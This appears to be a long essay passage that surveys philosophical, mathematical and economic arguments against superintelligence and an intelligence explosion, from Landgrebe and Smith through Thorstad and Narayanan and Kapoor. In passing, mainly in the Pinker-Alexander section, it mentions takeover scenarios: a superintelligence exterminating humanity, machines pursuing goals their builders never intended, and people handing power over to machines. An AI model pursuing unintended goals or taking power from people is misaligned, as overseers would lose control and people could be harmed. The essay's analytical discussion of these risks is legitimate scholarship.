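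Another problem is that Landgrebe and Smith move from "nobody knows how" to "nobody can". Their example of a mathematical impossibility is Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no comparable proof about the brain. Rapaport argues that they show at most that no *known* mathematics is adequate. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the calculus. He and Landgrebe also cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled such a revolution out. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said much the same about the calculus. Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) makes the general point that only a logical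 or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition uncomputable, and that none has won general acceptance.

Landgrebe and Smith have a better point about the world in which a machine has to act. The world is also a complex system, so any machine will meet situations that its training didn't cover. They ask for a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, and they are surely right that nobody can supply that. But human drivers aren't that reliable either. Like people, a machine has to act on an incomplete picture of the world, and the useful comparison is how many serious accidents each causes.

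Their claim about dialogue is the easiest to test. In a passage Rapaport quotes, they say it is impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. The first edition came out in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. A year later Rapaport, who doesn't think ChatGPT understands anything, wrote that it arguably does respond appropriately throughout a conversation.

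The second edition applies the argument to language models. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, a reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith say that these models understand neither their prompts nor their own answers and only compute the most likely sequence of symbols. This may be true, but it is close to Searle's point, whereas Landgrebe and Smith had set out to show that machines could not hold such conversations at all.

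### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors claim to have proved mathematically that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but deny that anybody can feasibly build a machine that has it. They conclude that any AI systems people build in the short run are "at best decoys".

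Their theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal access to data. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation, and n is the size of the problem. The fraction is the chance that a random guess succeeds. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 5 percent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, provided it doesn't shrink too fast, and her method doesn't have to work every time. These requirements are so weak that it would be remarkable if nobody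 could meet them.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- There is a finite set of behaviours, and a fixed number of them is acceptable in each situation.
- A computer can draw examples from D quickly. D can otherwise be any distribution at all.
- Some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast method of solution, even one that uses randomness. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.
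- The program can be of any kind. When Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reported on a talk by van Rooij, it described the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already know to be intractable. Each example is a string of ones and zeros with a label of one or zero. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method that worked for every distribution. She could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it kept failing, there would almost certainly be none. That would be a fast way to solve an intractable problem, so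 she can't have such a method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the proof's flaw to the phrase "every distribution". The proof introduces D as the distribution of human behaviour but needs D to be arbitrary. It therefore establishes only a worst-case result, that for any learning method there is *some* distribution it can't learn in a reasonable time. Computer scientists have known that since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody expects a program to learn it from examples. Human behaviour hasn't been shown to be that hard to learn, and much of it is highly structured, as when chess players make legal moves.

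He supports this with a reductio. He replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs labelled with what they show, and every step still follows. It would follow that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

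The worst-case setting is also limited because intractability describes how the work grows as problems get larger. Finding the shortest route through any number of cities is intractable in the same sense, yet people solve particular cases every day.

One suggested way to repair the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this, because their working memory is small and they would generally need pen and paper. If the written steps are in the data, the learning may become much easier.

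A repaired proof would also have to account for the built-in biases of learning methods. The network that learned ImageNet had a design suited to images, and engineers may find one suited to human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that they will, or that learning human behaviour is tractable. His rebuttal has since appeared in the journal that published the proof.

In a later article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim and stress that human abilities cope with an unbounded range of situations, while careful tests can expose the limits of impressive-looking AI systems without much difficulty. A failed test is good evidence about the system tested, but it doesn't fill the gap in the proof, which still needs a mathematical description of the distribution of human behaviour and a demonstration that this particular distribution is hard to learn.

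Guerzhoy has since added an argument from evolution that resembles Chalmers's. If people are physical organisms produced by a physical process, and producing such organisms really is intractable, then the Earth was exponentially lucky. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt one of the unproven assumptions about hard problems than to believe in that much luck. His argument counts against the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It is weaker against the theorem itself, because evolution did not work by copying examples of human behaviour.

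### What each argument would rule out

Only Landgrebe and Smith's argument has a conclusion that would rule out superintelligence by itself. Its weakest premise, that emulating the brain is the only way to achieve superintelligence, is the one it needs to reach that conclusion. The table is based on the assumption that each argument succeeds.

| Argument | Would it rule out superintelligence? | Reason |
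|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Only with a further premise, and only for computers | A computer would miss some mathematical truths, but could still surpass people in virtually every domain unless the missing ability matters to most intellectual work |
| Dreyfus | No, it rules out one method | Hand-written rules would fail, and perhaps machines without bodies, but robots could still learn skills |
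| Searle | No, it concerns something else | Running a program would not produce understanding, whatever the program could do |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Yes | No machine could equal human intelligence, so none could exceed it |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | No, it rules out one method | Learning from examples of human behaviour would take too long, but AlphaZero learned from its own games, and a superintelligence need not behave like a person |

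## The case that intelligence is not one scale

Other critics accept that machines can outdo people at chess, arithmetic or proving theorems, but object to the idea that a machine could be smarter than people in general. They doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that minds have more or less of. Enthusiasts often talk as though it is. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in 2026 of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". It is unclear what "1,000 times smarter" would mean in a field such as history.

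### Many kinds of mind

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly thought that ranking minds on a ladder repeated an old mistake about evolution, since every living species has been evolving for the same length of time and has adapted to its own way of life.

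He also argued that no single machine is likely to be best at everything. Engineers who improve a device in one respect usually make it worse in another, so a general-purpose mind should do each job less well than a mind specialised for it. He pointed out that two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything the body can do.

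Such trade-offs are strictest when resources are fixed, as a brain's are. A company can give an AI system more processors and let it call on specialised programs. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows it to be a network of computers. If machines as a group surpassed people at every kind of intellectual work, somebody could connect them into such a network, whereas a crane and a racing car are much harder to combine.

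Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, similarly argued in 2026 that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", as The Week reports. AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. Riemer and Peter think we overlook this because the systems talk like us.

An article in the online magazine Persuasion goes further and calls intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue. It relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have several intelligences, such as linguistic, spatial and musical ones. This is weak support, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The article's point about exams is better. Lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a machine that passes the exam may still be unable to practise law. The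 exam works for people because those who pass it usually have many other abilities that it doesn't test, which a machine may lack. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't reason as people do and how researchers could measure it better.

Bostrom's definition withstands these objections because it compares machines with people one domain at a time. A machine that was a much better chemist, novelist and negotiator than any person, and so on through virtually every domain anyone cares about, would be superintelligent even if nobody could combine these abilities into a single score. To rule that out, Kelly would have to show that people will stay ahead in many domains that matter more than remembering where acorns are buried, which squirrels still do better than people.

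### Brains, tools and culture

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that people need a suitable body, environment and culture, as well as a brain, to solve problems. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days, and a child who grows up without other people doesn't learn to speak.

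Chollet thought that among people with ordinary upbringings, extra intelligence makes little difference beyond a certain point. The physicist Richard Feynman reportedly scored about 126 on an IQ test, and many mediocre scientists score as high. Chollet also argued that most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our heads, in books, tools and other people, and that no individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own.

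Civilisation improves itself, since scientists make tools that help with more science, but Chollet saw no sign of runaway improvement. The number of scientists had grown exponentially, yet he judged that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. He thought discoveries get harder as a field matures, and that researchers in a larger field find it harder to share what they know.

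These judgements about physics are rough, and economists have tried to measure the returns to research more directly. Chollet's argument from culture is weaker against machines than against a lone genius, because a language model starts with much of that culture and many copies of it could work together as scientists do. The environment also can't explain everything, because a chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't learn physics.

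Chollet later defined intelligence, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), as how efficiently a system acquires new skills within some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. To measure this, he published a set of puzzles with the paper, the first of the ARC-AGI tests. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build AGI and use it to speed up science. So he evidently thinks people can build human-level machines, and his earlier essay was arguing against a runaway increase in machine intelligence.

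### No free lunch

Chollet's essay also cites the "no free lunch" theorem as evidence that no method of solving problems is better than others in general. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. It concerns methods that search for a good option by trying options one after another, never the same one twice. For any two such methods, *a* and *b*:

Σ_f P(y | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, b)

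Here *f* is a problem, meaning a way of assigning a score to every option, and *y* is the list of scores a method has found after *m* tries. P is the probability of getting that list. The sum runs over every possible problem, so the equation means that neither method does better than the other across all of them combined.

Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. The first box has a prize in four of them, and the second box also has one in two of those four. If all eight arrangements are equally likely, you learn nothing about the next box by opening one, so no strategy can help.

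Wolpert had proved a similar result about prediction. For every possible sequence of days in which the sun rises 10,000 times and then rises again, there is another that is identical except that the sun doesn't rise on the last day. If all possible sequences count equally, the first 10,000 sunrises don't help predict whether the sun will rise the next day.

The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on our world because it gives every possible world equal weight, and almost all of them are noise. Our world has stable laws and much repetition, so a method that relies on such patterns does much better here than one that doesn't. The theorem also implies that, on average across all possible problems, a physicist does no better than an earthworm. If that ruled out machines with more general intelligence than people, it would also rule out people with more general intelligence than worms.

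### Intelligence as one number

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter avoided this difficulty by giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones. They had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed, according to *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus. From these they distilled the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2007 they turned it into a formula:

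Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The formula multiplies the agent's expected total reward in each environment that a computer could simulate by a weight that shrinks as the environment gets more complicated, then adds up the results. The agent is π, and μ is one environment from the set E. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

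So a single scale of intelligence is at least coherent. On Legg and Hutter's measure, however, intelligence has a fixed maximum, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no score exceeds 1. A machine might still rise far above people before it got near that maximum.

Nobody can use the formula to test a real machine, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the results also depend on the programming language used to measure the programs, and that a perverse choice of language can let a bad agent score close to the maximum. The formula also adds all environments together, so a machine could score higher than a person and still be worse at many things people care about, and Bostrom's definition is stricter in that respect.

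### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that includes an ending in which a superintelligence exterminates humanity. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling formal debates a spectator sport, and instead offered four arguments against such scenarios.

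Pinker does not think brains are magical, and the introduction to one of his essays describes him as a champion of the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. His first argument, which Alexander quotes in a reply, is that superintelligence scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, extrapolated from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and an omniscient superintelligence. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

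Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and machines to pass people at some point, and says his case needs nothing more complicated. Alexander also reminds Pinker of an earlier dispute, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Aaronson recalls that in 2022 Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 failed, for example, to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others, a problem GPT-4 solved easily.

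Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good argument that this will happen just below the human level. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

Alexander also argues that abilities are correlated. Psychologists summarise the correlations between people's test scores as a general factor, *g*, and he reports that researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. For machines, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' test scores. The research organisation Epoch AI likewise combines many tests into one score per model.

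The result for machines is less surprising than the one for people. Among children aged five to fifteen, spelling, arithmetic and shoe size are correlated because all three increase with age, even though bigger feet don't help with spelling. Newer AI models have generally had more computation and better data, so they tend to beat older ones at nearly everything, whether or not the abilities have anything else in common. This doesn't weaken Alexander's argument much, since it requires only that the abilities keep rising. He concedes that today's machines are uneven and expects further improvement to take them past people even where they are weakest. But that follows only if they keep improving in those areas, which a rising average doesn't guarantee.

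He is more persuasive when he recalls a 2017 parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Their mock argument is that some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake can be very long but only a few inches high, so size is not one quantity and talk of larger-than-human machines is confused. But a cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger however anyone balances height against weight. A machine that beat people in every domain would be more intelligent in the same way. Today's machines are more like the snake, ahead of people on some measures and behind on others.

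Alexander and Pinker are partly arguing about different claims. Alexander defends ordinary comparisons between minds, while Pinker attacks the leap from those comparisons to omniscience. Bostrom's definition doesn't require omniscience, so Pinker's objection doesn't refute it. However, the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 is no evidence that a mind can do without experiments. Pinker is surely right that every mechanism, including a person, is better at some problems than at others, but it doesn't follow that people will stay ahead at any of them.

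Much of the rest of their dispute is about what a powerful machine would do. Pinker thinks the scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, IT之家 reports. Alexander replies that a machine can have goals its builders never intended, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in which the novelist awards points to each man. Pinker sees a machine's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard against disaster, but Alexander expects people to hand over power anyway.

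In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a rejoinder published in November, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". This dispute bears heavily on how dangerous superintelligence would be, but very little on whether people can build it.

### More intelligent, but by how much?

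A ranking can be reliable without showing how far apart the ranked things are. Geologists rank minerals by which scratches which. On the Mohs scale, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but diamond is roughly four times as hard as corundum.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects to people who treat intelligence as though they knew the distances. Altman has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extended the line to AGI by 2027. A straight line through school grades means something only if the steps between the grades are comparable. This is a good objection to drawing the line, but GPT-4 is still more capable than GPT-2. Different claims about intelligence need different kinds of measurement:

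| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 | GPT-6 does better at nearly everything |
| A machine is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense | A large lead in virtually every domain, with each domain judged separately |
| Each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the last | A scale with equal units and a true zero |
| A machine is 1,000 times smarter than people | A scale with equal units and a true zero |

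The objection that intelligence is not one scale applies most strongly to the intelligence explosion, because Chalmers's chain of machines depends on proportionate increases in intelligence. His alternative version, in which one ability amplifies itself, partly avoids the objection. Researchers can measure how long machines take to make a given improvement in AI without putting a number on intelligence.

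### Better equipment

Some critics accept that machines may far outperform people but say that "super" describes their equipment and not their intellect. Faster processors, more memory and many copies would let a machine do what people do, only sooner and on a larger scale. On this view no idea is permanently beyond us, because an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. The physicist David Deutsch similarly argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything any other mind can.

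This argument depends on people having "enough time". If a machine does a thousand years of work in a day, as Bostrom imagines, nobody will live long enough to follow the explanation. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out the steps of any program, but might not understand it, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room follows a program without understanding Chinese. A machine could still be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense even if the critics are right about where its advantage comes from.

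### What thinking alone can't find out

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem without experiments. His and Pinker's objection to this belief is their strongest argument. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 but could be confident it existed only after experiments at a particle collider found it in 2012. Some rival theories did without it, and thinking alone could not have shown which was right. Similarly, if a company claims that its drug delays dementia by ten years, a direct test takes about ten years, however intelligent the people or machines running it.

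A more capable mind could learn more from the same observations, choose better experiments and run many of them at once. When Einstein worked out general relativity, the main observation in its favour was an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. Nobody knows how many other discoveries people could make from data they already have. The need for experiments varies by field. Mathematicians can do almost entirely without them, while biologists often have to wait for cells to grow. AI research is in between, since checking an idea usually means training a model.

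## The case for capable machines without a runaway

Someone can expect machines to surpass people at most intellectual work and still doubt that they would set off an intelligence explosion. Thorstad gives the most careful defence of this position in *Philosophical Studies*. Earlier critics had mostly attacked the idea of general intelligence or denied that machines would reach the human level soon. Thorstad accepts the idea and the timeline for the sake of argument and concentrates on what the singularity hypothesis assumes about growth.

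### Growth that has to last

Hyperbolic growth, in which even the percentage rate keeps rising, is a very strong assumption. Thorstad illustrates this with a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

The growth also has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that if it kept growing hyperbolically it would be infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Defenders of the hypothesis therefore have to show that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, not just that it is doing so now.

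A reader commenting on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would be like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents in the world. Thorstad is right about the hypothesis as its best-known defenders stated it, but people could lose control of events long before machines were a thousand times more intelligent than humans.

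### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. He argues that growth of this kind is so unusual that we should think it improbable until someone gives strong evidence for it, and that showing it is physically possible is not enough. Another of Kruus's readers pointed to research suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run. If so, further hyperbolic growth would not be extraordinary. How improbable an explosion seems before we consider the evidence depends on what we compare it with, so this argument is weak without the others.

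**Ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Research productivity in chip making fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, so chip makers kept Moore's law going only by hiring and spending far more.

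Machines might avoid one cause of this decline, the difficulty of mastering earlier findings. But Thorstad argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. He has good evidence that returns to research usually fall. He doesn't estimate how fast they would fall in AI research, though, and the case against a runaway depends heavily on that rate.

**One slow step can hold up the rest.** If a program takes ten hours to run and engineers cut nine of those hours to nothing, it still takes an hour. Thorstad expects self-improvement to be limited in a similar way, because mining materials, building factories and generating electricity all take time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes the same point about physical experiments, though Luuk thinks such delays affect purely digital work less.

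Some readers objected that developers can often work around a shortage. If they run out of data, they can use more computing power to generate some, or look for methods that need less. Another problem is that the program in the example still ends up ten times faster. If AI research sped up that much, five years of progress would take six months, which Chan and colleagues would call an explosion.

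**Growth runs into physical limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them together makes chips harder to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad thinks any way of improving AI will eventually meet obstacles like these, and most enthusiasts agree. His case would be much stronger if the limits were close to the human level. The end of Moore's law is not evidence that they are, because developers can also write better software and buy more chips.

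**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. If intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

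This argument seems the weakest of the five, because it depends on how we measure performance. Thompson and colleagues measured chess and Go in Elo points. A player who is 400 points ahead has odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead raises them to about a hundred to one. So a program that gains Elo points at a steady rate is improving its odds exponentially. Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to suggest better ones, but neither Elo points nor the odds of winning measure general intelligence.

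### Turing and Moore's law

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing. He suggested that Turing's ability to design things was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad calls this the observational argument and replies that one case can't show that the thesis holds through a long series of improvements, especially a case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available.

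He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did. As for design ability, it is far from obvious that Turing was only slightly better than average. These objections refute the example, but the thesis might still be true.

Bostrom gave more reasons than Chalmers did. In his formula, a system improves quickly if a lot of skilled effort goes into it (optimisation power) and it remains easy to improve (low recalcitrance). Thorstad grants that engineers could speed up the first brain emulation, give a machine far more to read, or run it on better hardware, but he sees no reason to think that any of this would be enough to reach superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, and they have helped us only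 to a limited degree. Experience since 2014 supports him, since developers have trained language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime without producing a superintelligence.

Thorstad says two of Bostrom's other suggestions merely restate the hope of an intelligence explosion. One is that we might be missing only one clever programming idea.

Bostrom's case for hyperbolic growth needed a further step. He asked readers to suppose that a system's capability, *I*, doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and improvements in software, while people put in a constant amount of effort. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if the system keeps getting easier to improve, so that:

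recalcitrance = 1 ÷ *I*

Once the system does most of the work itself, effort rises in proportion to *I* as well. Leaving out constants, the formula then gives:

rate of improvement = *I* ÷ (1 ÷ *I*) = *I*²

A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its own square reaches infinity in a finite time. If recalcitrance stayed constant instead, the rate would be proportional to *I*, and growth would be exponential.

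Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since doubling a chip's capacity took eighteen times as much research by the end of the period. And a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make a machine twice as intelligent. The record therefore suggests that recalcitrance was rising. This is Thorstad's most damaging point against Bostrom, because it removes the evidence for the hyperbolic curve. But it concerns chips, and AI software might be easier or harder to improve.

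### Can machines outrun the difficulty?

*Summary* (Harris, 2024) condensed Thorstad's paper for the same forum, and the most serious objections to Thorstad's paper came in the discussion below the summary. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI argued that hyperbolic growth is possible even when returns to research diminish strongly. He wrote that standard models of economic growth predict it if AI can replace people in most economically useful tasks and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers.

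Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 50 percent more work than the last, but also doubles the amount of work machines can do. The first doubling takes a year. The second takes one and a half times the work with twice the workforce, so it takes nine months. The third takes just under seven months, and so on. The times add up to four years, as in Solomonoff's calculation, even though each doubling is harder than the one before. If each doubling took more than twice the work of the last, progress would slow down.

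Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can overcome them by assuming stronger growth. He had offered them as one of five reasons for doubt, and had then looked for an argument strong enough to outweigh them. He added that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. He described belief in an economic singularity as a fringe view among economists, though one that many of them will discuss.

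His first answer is fair, but the second is less convincing because the same feedback could operate inside AI research even if the wider economy did not grow. Matthew Barnett made the related point that the two subjects are hard to separate, since economists regard new technology as the main cause of long-run growth. Harris, however, noted that an economy could grow ten times faster without any machine being able to overpower people.

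In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord partly supports the sceptics. He shows that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, because the time taken by each trip round the feedback loop has to shrink towards zero. But he also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity, which could still transform the world.

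### A weaker hypothesis

Sevilla also complained that Thorstad had merged two ideas, a sudden takeoff and a slower but still hyperbolic one. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed using "singularity" for something like the economy growing tenfold within a decade. That would be astonishing by historical standards, but very mild compared with Bostrom's 18 months.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author centre their reply to Thorstad and other critics on the distinction between a strong version of the hypothesis and a weak one. In their abstract, posted in *rebooting the singularity*, they argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend.

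In an interview for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, recorded in October 2025, Thorstad called the weak version "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion. He said its supporters drop both the accelerating growth and the enormous gap between machines and people, and he accused them of using the word "weak" to back out of what earlier writers had said. He did acknowledge that some researchers have built their own models in response to his arguments.

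He is entitled to hold Chalmers and Bostrom to what they wrote. But a more modest claim could still be true even if it is new, and an argument against growth by orders of magnitude does not rule out several years of very fast progress. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes this middle view. Its author considers the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change language models' abilities enough to matter for safety.

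The weaker claim also has difficulties. A reader of Davidson's draft doubted that running twice as many copies of an AI researcher would produce twice as much research, because identical copies share the same blind spots. Davidson's co-author asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. The co-author argued that the copies could study different subjects and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less able ones. The reader agreed about the first few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to be a "groupthink factory". This disagreement is easier to settle than most in the debate, because companies can run many copies of a model and count the useful results.

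### Better at the job, or better at improving?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave several arguments against a runaway in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He allows that machines could surpass people but denies that a runaway would inevitably follow.

Some of his arguments overlap with Thorstad's. He expects diminishing returns and physical limits, and he notes, as Vinge did, that a dog whose brain ran faster would still not learn chess. He also argues that nothing about human intelligence makes it an obvious tipping point after which progress would take off, although enthusiasts treat it as one. Chan and colleagues' account of AI systems as extra researchers gives a reason to single out the human level, because machines at that level could replace the people who now do the research.

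Walsh also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, but it can't design a better AlphaZero. The distinction is a useful warning against treating every superhuman program as a step towards an intelligence explosion. It applies less to a machine that is good at AI research, because the task itself is then to improve AI systems.

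He argues from computational complexity that some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponential progress makes little difference. One example is finding the shortest route through a number of cities. With the standard exact method, each extra city roughly doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. If designing more intelligent machines is like this, enormous gains in speed would produce only small gains in intelligence. Nobody knows whether it is, and engineers need only a design that is better than the last, not the best possible one.

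### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, argues that AI will change the world in the way electricity and the internet did. They use "normal" to mean that people will remain in control and that the largest effects will take decades, not that AI is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate focuses too much on intelligence and too little on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago but are vastly more powerful, because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distrust charts that place mice, people and superintelligent machines along one line. People with AI tools will keep becoming more powerful too, and a machine can use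 its intelligence only as far as people give it access to money and equipment and let it make decisions.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a very intelligent machine could do whatever it liked, but it does less to rule out an explosion. If power comes mostly from accumulated technology, machines that invented technology quickly might gain a lot of power, and their owners might hand over decisions to them to keep up with competitors.

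Their other main argument is that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work are separate stages, each with its own pace. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

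The history is sound and gives strong reason to expect the wider economy to change more slowly than AI itself. An intelligence explosion, however, could begin inside a few companies that adopt their own tools immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to that process only if AI research depends on experience from the outside world, as it does for products such as self-driving cars but may not for better training methods. They also doubt that much more research would bring as much more progress, because AI researchers have a history of crowding around fashionable ideas, and most of them neglected neural networks for decades.

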